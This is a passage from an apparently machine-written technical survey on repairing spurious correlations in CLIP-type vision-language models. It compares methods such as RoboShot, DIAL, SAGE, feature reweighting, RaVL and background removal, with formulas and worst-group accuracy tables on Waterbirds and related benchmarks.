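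Photographs of backgrounds worked better than words. Removing the direction of a random photograph of the same kind of place, such as another lake, raised accuracy to 57.9%. But the user must first identify the kind of place where each bird was photographed, which is a large part of the task, and Dai and Joshi present these results as an upper limit.

They also removed the direction of a random photograph of any place, which requires no such knowledge, and accuracy still rose to 42.7%. A random kitchen or street has little to do with a bird's background, so part of the gain may come from shifting the balance of predictions between the two classes. If a model calls too many birds "landbird", anything that makes "waterbird" more likely will raise accuracy on waterbirds in forests, even if the model relies on the forest as much as before. Worst-group accuracy alone therefore cannot show how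 much of the gain comes from relying less on the background.

### RoboShot and DIAL

A person using these projections has to know the spurious feature and describe it. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives this job to a language model. The method, RoboShot, has three steps:

- The user gives a language model a description of the task and asks for harmful and helpful concepts. For birds, a harmful concept might be the background and a helpful one the shape of the feet.
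- The text encoder turns the answers into directions, and the method removes the harmful directions from the embeddings one at a time.
- The method then enlarges the part of each embedding that lies along the helpful directions.

The paper acknowledges that the language model's suggestions are imperfect, because a direction meant to represent a harmful feature also has some weight on other features. A wrong suggestion can therefore do the same damage as the slanted direction in the two-number example.

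Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, look for the direction inside the image embeddings instead. Their method, DIAL, uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *From What to How* used to break CLIP's representations into components. The user supplies the name of the spurious feature, such as "water background". CLIP itself then sorts the images into those that seem to show the feature and those that do not. Each component $j$ gets the score

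$$S_j=\left(\bar z_j^{\,\text{with}}-\bar z_j^{\,\text{without}}\right)\cos(d_j,\,g(t_a))$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the component's average activation in each set of images, $d_j$ is its direction and $g(t_a)$ is the text embedding of the spurious feature. A high score means that the component is more active when the feature is present and also matches its name. DIAL projects out the components with the largest scores, but only from images whose embeddings lie unusually far from others with the same predicted class. These are the images that a spurious feature has most likely pulled towards the wrong class.

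Two sets of researchers have compared RoboShot and DIAL on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Comparison | Model | Untouched | RoboShot | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 59.7% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ConvNeXt | 47.2% | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
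| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 45.2% | 68.7% |

Both methods helped every model here, but the gains varied widely. DIAL added 37 points to the ViT-L/14 in a test by DIAL's developers, but only 5 to 18 points to the models that Zaazou and Thomas tested. The gain for SigLIP 2, the only model in the table from 2025, was among the smallest. Zaazou and Thomas also tried DIAL on real photographs from CounterAnimal. When the task was to distinguish bramblings from bulbuls, DIAL raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 42.0%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

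Ideal Words, a much simpler method, did about as well as DIAL on Waterbirds in Yalavarthi and colleagues' comparison. It averages the embeddings of prompts that combine a class with each background, so that the prompt for "waterbird" isn't biased towards land or water. It reached 64.2% with the ViT-L/14 and 60.3% with the ViT-B/32. But on chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, it cut worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 23.5%. On images of skin lesions, calibrated projection cut worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 21.4%, although DIAL raised it to 68.4%. Success on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to whether a method is safe to use in medicine.

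Yalavarthi and colleagues also developed DIAL+ for cases in which nobody knows the spurious feature. It switches off one component at a time, records whether the model's prediction changes, and then removes the components that change predictions most often among the unusual images. DIAL+ reached 69.2% with the ViT-L/14, slightly more than DIAL, but only 42.3% with the ViT-B/32, less than a point above the unmodified model. A component that often changes predictions may also represent a core feature, and DIAL+ doesn't have the spurious feature's name to check it against.

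### SAGE and the wording of prompts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, leave the embeddings alone and choose a different prompt for each image. They start from 80 templates, such as "a bright photo of a" followed by the class name. For image $x$ and template $j$, they calculate the difference between the best-matching and worst-matching class:

$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_c\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c^{\,j})\big)-\min_c\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c^{\,j})\big)$$

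The method then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest difference between the two class scores, without anyone having to name a spurious feature. Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt affected by the background gives the two classes similar scores, so a large difference suggests that the model is using the bird.

This argument is weak, because a misleading background can also produce a large difference in favour of the wrong class. The paper's theorem describes such a case, since it assumes that the right class gets a probability near zero, which would make the two scores far apart. Templates with larger differences did have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but the paper reports no such check for Waterbirds.

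Their control experiments show how much of SAGE's gain comes simply from replacing a poor prompt. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Prompts | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an image of landbird" / "waterbird" | 27.6% | 41.0% | 36.7% |
| All 80 templates averaged | 33.3% | 48.4% | 36.2% |
| One template at random | 39.6% | 45.8% | 40.1% |
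| Template chosen by SAGE | 47.8% | 41.3% | 44.9% |

With the ViT-L/14, SAGE improves on the first prompt by 20 points, but picking a template at random improves on it by 12. With the ResNet-50, SAGE does worse than a random template. Averaged over the five models, SAGE beats a random template by about 5 points.

These differences also make it hard to compare scores from different papers. Chuang and colleagues report 45.3% for an unmodified ViT-L/14 with the prompt "This is a picture of a landbird," almost as high as the 47.8% Ye and colleagues get after their repair. Yalavarthi and colleagues report a baseline of 31.9% for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Published scores for this architecture without any repair differ by about 18 points, and the template alone can account for at least 12 of those.

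The choice of model matters about as much. With the same prompt, Ye and colleagues' five models ranged from 27.5% to 50.0%.

Class names may matter even more than the template. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are unusual words that contain the name of the background, and captions are more likely to contain "albatross". Species names may partly explain the 70.1% that Ranasinghe and colleagues obtained for OpenAI's CLIP, although the researchers also did not follow the usual zero-shot rule. The template alone would be very unlikely to explain a score above 80% from an unmodified ViT-L/14, so one would need to check the class names, training data and classification method.

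Any claim about a repair should therefore include the untouched model's score with the same prompts. One comparison isn't enough, because a repair can help one model and hurt another. In Ye and colleagues' tests, RoboShot raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 48.1% but lowered the ResNet-50's from 41.0% to 27.6%. Averaged over all five models, worst-group accuracy rose by about 5 points and overall accuracy fell by about 13.

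### Attributes taken from the images

Another way to improve a prompt is to describe what the object looks like. Developers often ask a language model for such descriptions, for example that a strawberry is red and has seeds. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these descriptions contribute. With a CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet, class names alone gave 55.3% accuracy, and names with descriptions gave 59.5%. Descriptions alone gave 15.5%.

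The language model generates descriptions without access to the test images, so they fit typical examples of the class. A description can therefore add a spurious feature to a prompt that did not have one. For example, all the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless drawings, so including the word "red" lowers the score of the correct class.

Gare and colleagues instead used labelled images to choose the attributes. They measured the similarity of each image to a large list of words, trained a linear probe on these similarities, and kept the words with the highest weights for each class. They kept both encoders fixed. Without class names in the prompt, selecting five attributes per class from the language model's own list raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%, so selection alone helped. A longer list of attributes raised accuracy to 23.8%. With class names, the benefit was small. Even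 100 selected attributes per class gave 60.8%, compared with 59.5% for the language model's descriptions.

A related method needs only unlabelled images from the new setting. The researchers compared the average attribute scores of ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch and found that "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon" had increased the most in the sketches. Adding the top five words to the prompts, as in "a cartoon photo of a strawberry", raised accuracy on the sketches from 31.6% to 35.3%. This helps when the whole collection has changed in the same way, so it would not help much with Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are mixed.

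Gare and colleagues tested a spurious feature more directly by searching the web for fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines and purple lemons. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary pictures of the 37 classes and 51.3% on the unusual ones, and it often confused yellow aubergines with lemons. Some of the unusual pictures were drawings or had artificial colours, so colour may not account for the whole drop. Prompts with selected attributes raised accuracy to 85.6% on the ordinary pictures and 55.1% on the unusual ones.

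The attributes improved results on unusual colours by about 4 points, but the gap between the two sets hardly changed, going from 29.8 to 30.5 points. The model became better at recognising fruit and vegetables in general without becoming less dependent on colour. In early experiments, the researchers also edited the attributes by hand, for example replacing "yellow" with "purple" for an unusual lemon. This brought only small gains, even though the edited attributes gave the exact colour of the object.

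## Finding the spurious feature and retraining on labelled examples

Developers can use labelled pictures from the task to change how much weight a classifier gives each feature in an embedding, which allows a stronger repair than new prompts do. This only works if the embedding contains the core feature.

### Core features that the classifier underuses

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this on Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on versions of the dataset with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested it on the usual images and on birds pasted onto plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

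| Training birds on their usual background | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background did very badly on such images. On a plain grey background, however, it was almost as accurate as the network trained on balanced data. It could recognise the birds, but a misleading background had more influence on its predictions.

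ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so some of this ability probably came from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top half always matched the class, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new linear classifier trained on their embeddings could still identify the digits and clothes well, but the vehicles less well. When the top half matched the class in 99% of images, the new classifier could identify all three. A much easier feature can therefore suppress a harder one, as Chen and colleagues found, but a few exceptions in the training data may prevent this.

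A version of the two-feature model explains why a classifier would underuse a core feature that is available to it. Suppose the background $a$ is exactly +1 or −1, with no noise, and still matches the class with probability $p$. If the core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier with the fewest errors on such data chooses the class by the sign of

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,z_{\text{core}}+a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

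With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.95$, the best classifier for the training data gives the core feature a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 2.94. It classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 1.47, which happens 32% of the time. If the data are balanced, $p$ is one half and the logarithm is zero, so the best classifier ignores the background and is right 84% of the time on every group.

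### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' method, applies this idea in three steps:

- Train a network in the usual way, or take one that somebody has already trained, and remove its last layer.
- Build a small balanced set from held-out images by keeping the whole of the smallest group and equally large random samples of the others.
- Train a new last layer on the embeddings of these images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten different samples and average the weights.

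Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, reached 91.4% and 88.9% but requires the class and background of every training image. Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue on data like the training set.

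Sometimes the main problem is in the layers before the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape and less on texture by retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures. On images whose shape and texture suggested different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81.4%.

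### Automatic feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting requires somebody to name the spurious feature and label it in enough images to fill every group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes instead. They train it on 80% of the training images and apply it to the remaining 20%. If the network relies on the background, many of its errors will be on birds in unusual places. They then retrain the last layer on that 20%, giving image $i$ the weight

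$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the right class and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for differences in class size. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on the mistakes. With $\gamma=4.4$, a bird with a probability of 0.1 counts about 42 times as much as one of the same class with 0.95. At this setting each of the four Waterbirds groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the images. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

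Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4%. The method uses group labels only to choose $\gamma$ and the other settings, and five labelled birds gave nearly the full benefit. With the same five birds, deep feature reweighting did worse than leaving the model unrepaired.

On CelebA the automatic method reached only 82.0%. The network also does badly on another group, which is 14 times as large as the group of blond men and so receives most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. This suggests that errors alone do not always contain enough information to identify the rare group.

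Results were weaker on a medical task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two collections, where the collection was the spurious feature. Ordinary training gave 95.3% average accuracy but only 4.4% on the worst group. Automatic reweighting raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0% but lowered the average to 70.1%. Deep feature reweighting raised the worst group further, to 59.8%, with an average of 64.2%. Random guessing would get about 50% in every group, so neither method produced a classifier that a doctor could trust.

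### Reweighting CLIP and SigLIP 2

Those experiments used ordinary image classifiers from before 2025. Zaazou and Thomas applied both methods to the embeddings of CLIP and SigLIP 2 in 2026. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when 95% or 100% of the training birds have their usual background:

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
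| Zero-shot, no training | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 89.1% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |

At 95%, retraining one layer on reweighted data beats fine-tuning the whole CLIP model on the original data by 17 to 19 points. It also beats DIAL, the best training-free correction in the same comparison, by about 30 points. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain enough information to classify the birds.

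At 100% there are no waterbirds on land to give more weight to, and Zaazou and Thomas leave out the reweighting methods, which earlier work had shown to fail in this case. In the formula above, the weight of the background grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The linear probe on CLIP's embeddings scores 27 points below zero-shot classification at 100%, so training on labelled examples can be worse than not training. BAP, a method that makes the encoder itself less sensitive to backgrounds, still reaches 91.8%.

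Reweighting recovered less on the task of classifying gender in photographs. In the training set, 95% of the women appeared in kitchens and 95% of the men on construction sites. A linear probe on CLIP's embeddings reached 23.4% accuracy on the worst group. Automatic reweighting raised this to 64.7%, and deep feature reweighting raised it to 66.8%.

### Fine-tuning with descriptions of the spurious feature

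Developers fine-tuning a CLIP-type model can also express the correction in words. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, kept both of CLIP's encoders fixed and trained only the layers that project their outputs into the shared embedding space. They added terms to the contrastive loss to pull examples of the same class together and push different classes apart. Further terms do the same for groups, separating waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land. The group terms can use labelled images or text prompts that name the background, and the text version needs no labels for individual images.

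On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning | 77.1% | 89.7% |
| Group terms from text | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| Group terms from labelled images | 77.5% | 90.5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of 23 and 32 points over supervised fine-tuning, but ordinary contrastive fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of both gains. The extra terms more clearly changed which parts of the image influenced the ResNet-50. In its worst group, a score for the overlap between the model's heatmap and the bird rose from 0.13 to 0.50 with text and to 0.59 with labelled images. The score hardly changed for the larger model, and such heatmaps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

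The strong result for contrastive fine-tuning seems to contradict the results on ColoredCOCO, where Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy was highest on a validation set, whereas Wang and colleagues chose their settings by standard accuracy. But this difference cannot explain why contrastive fine-tuning beat supervised fine-tuning in Yang and colleagues' experiments, since both methods used the same stopping rule. Keeping the encoders fixed may have helped by letting contrastive fine-tuning build on what CLIP's prompts already meant.

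### Dual risk minimisation

Developers can describe the core feature instead of the spurious one. In *Dual Risk Minimization*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a short visual description of each class, without its surroundings. For a cougar, GPT-4 wrote "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head."

In one example, altering the background of a picture of a balance beam reduced the picture's similarity to the prompt "An image of balance beam" by 28.6%, but reduced its similarity to a description of the beam by only 1.7%. Altering the beam itself raised the picture's similarity to the prompt by 7.6% and reduced its similarity to the description by 57.0%.

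Fine-tuning then minimises two losses together:

$$R(\theta;\ \text{ordinary prompts, class labels})+\lambda\,R(\theta;\ \text{descriptions, soft labels})$$

The soft labels record how clearly each picture shows the core feature. Before fine-tuning, CLIP compares every training picture of a cougar with the description. The best match gets a label of 100% cougar and the worst match gets 0%, with the remaining probability spread over other classes. A picture that barely shows the cougar therefore does little to train the model to associate forest with cougars. After training, the method averages the predictions from the two sets of prompts.

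The researchers tested this on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs with the same kind of shift to new locations that Beery and colleagues studied. They used an F1 score out of 100, which combines missed and false detections and counts all species equally. With a CLIP ViT-L/14, ordinary contrastive fine-tuning scored 41.9 at new locations and dual risk minimisation scored 49.2. After the same training, the ordinary prompts alone scored 45.1 and the descriptions alone 47.2, so averaging the two added at least 2 points. The soft labels also need careful scaling, since using CLIP's raw similarities lowered the score to 24.2.

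On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the method raised a ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 60.2% to 63.2% but lowered its standard accuracy by 0.6 points. None of these tests isolates the background, so the gains are good evidence that the model is more robust to new settings but only indirect evidence that it relies less on spurious features.

### A few bad attributes in few-shot training

Descriptions from a language model can also contain spurious features. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, inspected the attributes that two existing methods used to adapt CLIP with 16 labelled images per class. For a mountain bike, a language model suggested wheels and a handle but also trees and a road. Only about 6% of the attributes were spurious, but removing them by hand raised accuracy on classes outside the training set from 65.3% to 67.7% for one method and from 66.1%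 to 67.7% for the other.

Telling the language model to focus on the object itself hardly helped, reducing the spurious share from 6.1% to 5.8%. Li and colleagues gave a stricter instruction that excluded surroundings, which may work better.

Tian and colleagues automated the inspection with a method called spurious attribute probing. GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about images, lists the attributes it finds in a class's training pictures and labels each one as part of the object or not. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from an image's similarity to each attribute. An attribute outside the object counts as spurious if its weight is at least as high as that of the lowest-weighted part of the object. This rule excludes attributes that appear in the pictures but hardly affect the prediction.

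A second procedure, spurious attribute shielding, uses the list of spurious features during training. If streetlights are a spurious feature of vehicles, it adds a temporary class of streetlight pictures, either generated by an AI model or taken from LAION. The model has to distinguish these from vehicles, so a streetlight alone is no longer enough to classify an image as a vehicle.

To test shielding, the researchers removed test images that resembled the spurious attributes they had found. On the remaining images, shielding raised accuracy by 3.1 to 5.5 points across three datasets and three training methods, while accuracy on the full test sets changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points. For one training method on ImageNet, accuracy on the remaining images rose from 63.1% to 68.6%, compared with 73.8% on the full test set with shielding. These figures probably overstate the benefit of shielding, because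 the researchers used the same list of attributes for training and for selecting test images. Any spurious feature that GPT-4V missed would have stayed in the test images unnoticed.

### Finding the feature with an object detector

Outside benchmarks, developers often do not know which spurious feature to correct. To find candidates, Yang and colleagues ran an object detector on labelled images and compared a model's accuracy on images with and without each detected object. CLIP's ResNet-50 recognised baby pacifiers in only 30.8% of the ImageNet pacifier images without a baby, 69 percentage points less than in those with one. It also did much worse on can openers when there was no can in the image.

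A large difference does not prove that a feature is spurious. CLIP might do worse on taxis that are not yellow, for example, and somebody has to decide whether yellow is part of what makes a taxi. The detector can also only find objects on its list, which may not include a watermark or a strip of metal.

### RaVL

RaVL (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) groups parts of images that the model represents similarly, so it doesn't need a fixed list of candidate features. It is designed for CLIP-type models fine-tuned on a specialised collection, such as X-rays with doctors' reports. To find the spurious feature, it needs images with class labels, but not group labels.

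The method first cuts each image into regions, computes an embedding for each region and sorts the embeddings into clusters. In a collection of animal photographs, one cluster might contain flowers and another butterfly wings.

RaVL then checks whether a cluster leads to errors. Suppose the model labels a picture of a beetle on a flower "butterfly". RaVL finds the region that best matches the word "butterfly" and records whether that region belongs to the flower cluster. For each class in which flowers lower accuracy, it calculates the share of errors for which this is true. The highest share is the cluster's influence score, and RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25.

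The remaining clusters are ranked by how much accuracy depends on their presence. For cluster $c$ and class $y$, the performance gap is

$$G_c^y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the number of images with the feature and the accuracy on them, and $n_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the same for images without it. If 80 butterfly pictures have flowers and 20 do not, with accuracies of 90% and 50%, the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The first factor prevents a handful of odd pictures from dominating the ranking. RaVL adds up the absolute gaps over all classes and puts the cluster with the largest total first.

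To repair the model, RaVL fine-tunes it again with extra terms in the loss. One of them, for an image $i$ whose caption names class $y_i$, is

$$-\log\frac{m(R_i,y_i)}{m(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}m(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}e^{s(r,y_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $R_i$ contains the image's regions outside the spurious cluster, $S$ contains all the spurious regions in the batch, and $s$ is similarity. The function $m(R,y)$ is $e^{s/\tau}$ for the region in $R$ that best matches the class name. The loss falls when the butterfly matches "butterfly" better than flowers and other animals do.

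### How well RaVL works

To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues planted known correlations in fine-tuning data and kept 654 cases in which a model had learned them. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions that RaVL ranked highest showed the planted feature, and this rose to 91.1% for the strongest correlations. They report a 191% improvement over the closest alternative, but that was a random ordering, which scored 21.2%. For the strongest correlations, the best competing method scored 42.0%. RaVL also received the correct outlines of the regions, which a user would have to obtain from another model.

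RaVL's retraining had more modest results. In 106 cases with real photographs where RaVL had reliably found the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with its retraining, compared with 31.0% with standard fine-tuning and 37.7% when the rarer examples were simply repeated more often.

The researchers also ran the discovery step on 12 publicly available models in which nobody had planted a spurious feature. A CLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.2 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign with writing. PubMedCLIP, a medical model, was 15.3 points better at identifying an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. The clips are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the role of the sign is less clear. Pictures with signs may also show the restaurant from a more recognisable angle, and either could explain the gap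 in accuracy.

### SPELUNKA

RaVL starts from classification errors, so it does not apply directly to tasks with no right answer, such as searching for pictures of a "good person". *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases. It needs a search query and a collection of images of one kind, such as faces, but no labels.

A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions and merges synonyms. The model under test then ranks the images by similarity to the query. SPELUNKA compares how often each item appears among the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection, and reports differences too large to be due to chance.

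The captions will contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not change the direction of the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that do not, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If the captioner mentions a smile in 60% of smiling portraits and 10% of others, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top results as for the rest. This assumption could fail if the top results are mostly clear close-ups, where smiles are easier to detect.

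When AIMv2, another image-text model, searched a collection of faces for "person", it favoured some groups. Asian women were 18.7 points more common among its top results than in the collection, and Asian men 16.9 points. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection, and 14 of 15 differences found across several models were in the same direction. The associations therefore seem to come mostly from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

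The check on Waterbirds is much weaker. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that SPELUNKA found a link between background and bird.

The researchers also tested whether the items could predict which images a CLIP model would rank in the top 5%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 16 items scored 0.93 on average. For jewellery, SPELUNKA scored 0.93 and two adapted versions of RaVL scored 0.69 and 0.74. But those versions cut every image into quarters, which seldom isolate an object, so the comparison is weak evidence of how RaVL would perform with proper regions. A high score also doesn't mean the items are spurious, because core features predict the ranking too. Parent and colleagues leave a person to decide which items are spurious, as Yang and colleagues did with the yellow taxi.

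## Removing the background from the image or from the encoder

When the spurious feature is the background, developers can remove it more directly than by reweighting examples. They can erase everything but the object from each image before classifying it, or retrain the encoder so that the background hardly affects the embedding.

### Classifying each object on its own

Rubinstein and colleagues' OCCAM, the method used in their grey-background test on CounterAnimal, removes the background from the image and needs no training. A segmentation model first outlines the objects, and a simple rule discards outlines that touch most of the image's corners and edges, since these are probably background. CLIP then classifies a separate grey-background crop of each remaining object, and the program keeps one result.

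The difficult step is deciding which result to keep. In their main experiments, as on CounterAnimal, the researchers used the true label to choose the crop. They also tried a rule that doesn't use the label. It runs $M=5$ CLIP models on each crop $r$ and keeps the crop with the lowest average entropy:

$$H(r)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{c}p_{k,c}(r)\log p_{k,c}(r)$$

where $p_{k,c}(r)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. The table gives results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, a model from 2021:

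| Test | Whole picture | Object chosen with the label | Object chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |

ImageNet-9 pictures show objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds taken from other classes. ImageNet-D contains AI-generated pictures of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

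The 83.6% for whole Waterbirds pictures is unusually high for an unmodified ViT-L/14, probably because Rubinstein and colleagues used bird species names in the prompts and then sorted the species into the two classes. They did the same with car models for UrbanCars.

Using the label to choose the crop could inflate the scores, because with only two classes the rule can succeed whenever any crop happens to favour the right one. If a picture had five crops and each favoured a class at random, at least one would favour the right class 97% of the time. This seems to matter little on Waterbirds, where using the true outlines of the birds gave 96.7% and the rule chose something other than the bird in only five of 100 sampled pictures. Rubinstein and colleagues report no such check for UrbanCars, so the 95.2% obtained without the label is better evidence than the 100%.

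Without the label, the method still helped on three of the four tests but made results on ImageNet-9 worse. An even simpler rule, which keeps the crop with the highest probability for any class, lowered the Waterbirds score to 78.6%, perhaps because a crop of forest can match the name of a forest bird with high probability. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) similarly reports that, within whole pictures from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches matched a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird" better than the object's own patches did, in every group. Patches inside a picture also carry some information from their surroundings, so separate crops may behave differently.

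On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two rules were almost equally good at telling the main object from everything else. Choosing with the label scored 0.901 and the entropy rule scored 0.896, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the entropy rule was 9 points behind on Waterbirds. How well a rule finds the object in ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it works when the background is misleading.

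### Using the whole picture as well

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, choose the object without the label and keep the whole picture as an alternative. An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like a complete object. The program multiplies this score by the classifier's confidence $p_k$ and selects the box with the highest product. It then uses the prediction for that box only if

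$$w_k\,p_k>w_1\,p_{\text{full}}$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the picture and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the classifier's confidence on the whole picture. Otherwise, it uses the prediction for the whole picture. These are the results with a SigLIP 2 model from 2025:

| Test | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
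| ImageNet-R | 85.6% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| CounterAnimal, hard set | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Removing the surroundings lowered accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet and lowered it even on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are random. Some of this loss comes from boxes drawn around the wrong thing, and some from removing useful context. Janouskova and colleagues also tested a CLIP-type model for biology on fungi. Its accuracy fell from 18.6% to 13.6% when the image showed only the fungus, and they suggest that the surroundings help because many species grow in particular places. The detector was also less precise on the fungus images.

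The combination did at least as well as the whole picture on all five tests in the table, but it was 1.3 points worse on Hard ImageNet, a set of classes strongly tied to their backgrounds. Part of its advantage comes from combining two predictions, which often improves accuracy. It needs a detector and several runs of the classifier for every picture.

### A scene as the sum of its parts

Changing the encoder avoids this extra work at test time. Zaazou and Thomas based their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), on the observation that CLIP-type encoders roughly add up what a picture shows. They pasted objects from COCO onto scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and embedded the object, the background and the combined scene separately. With $v_o$, $v_b$ and $v_s$ for these embeddings, all scaled to length 1, the additivity score is

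$$S=\cos(v_s,\ v_o+v_b)$$

Averaged over 300,000 scenes, the score was 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. An ImageNet classifier scored 0.72, and DINOv2, which trains on images alone, scored 0.66. A high score means that the encoder still represents the background, but as a separate part of the embedding, which a classifier can pick up.

As with the text prompts, part of the score reflects how similar an encoder's embeddings are in general. If any two of the three embeddings had a cosine similarity of $c$, the score would be

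$$S=\frac{2c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

With $c=0.77$, this already gives 0.82. Zaazou and Thomas report typical similarities for text prompts but not for images, so part of the difference between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 may be unrelated to adding objects to backgrounds.

### How BAP trains the encoder

If a scene's embedding is the object's part plus the background's part, averaging over many backgrounds should leave mainly the object. BAP therefore starts by pasting one object $o$ onto $K$ random backgrounds $b_1,\dots,b_K$ and averaging the embeddings from the original encoder $f_0$:

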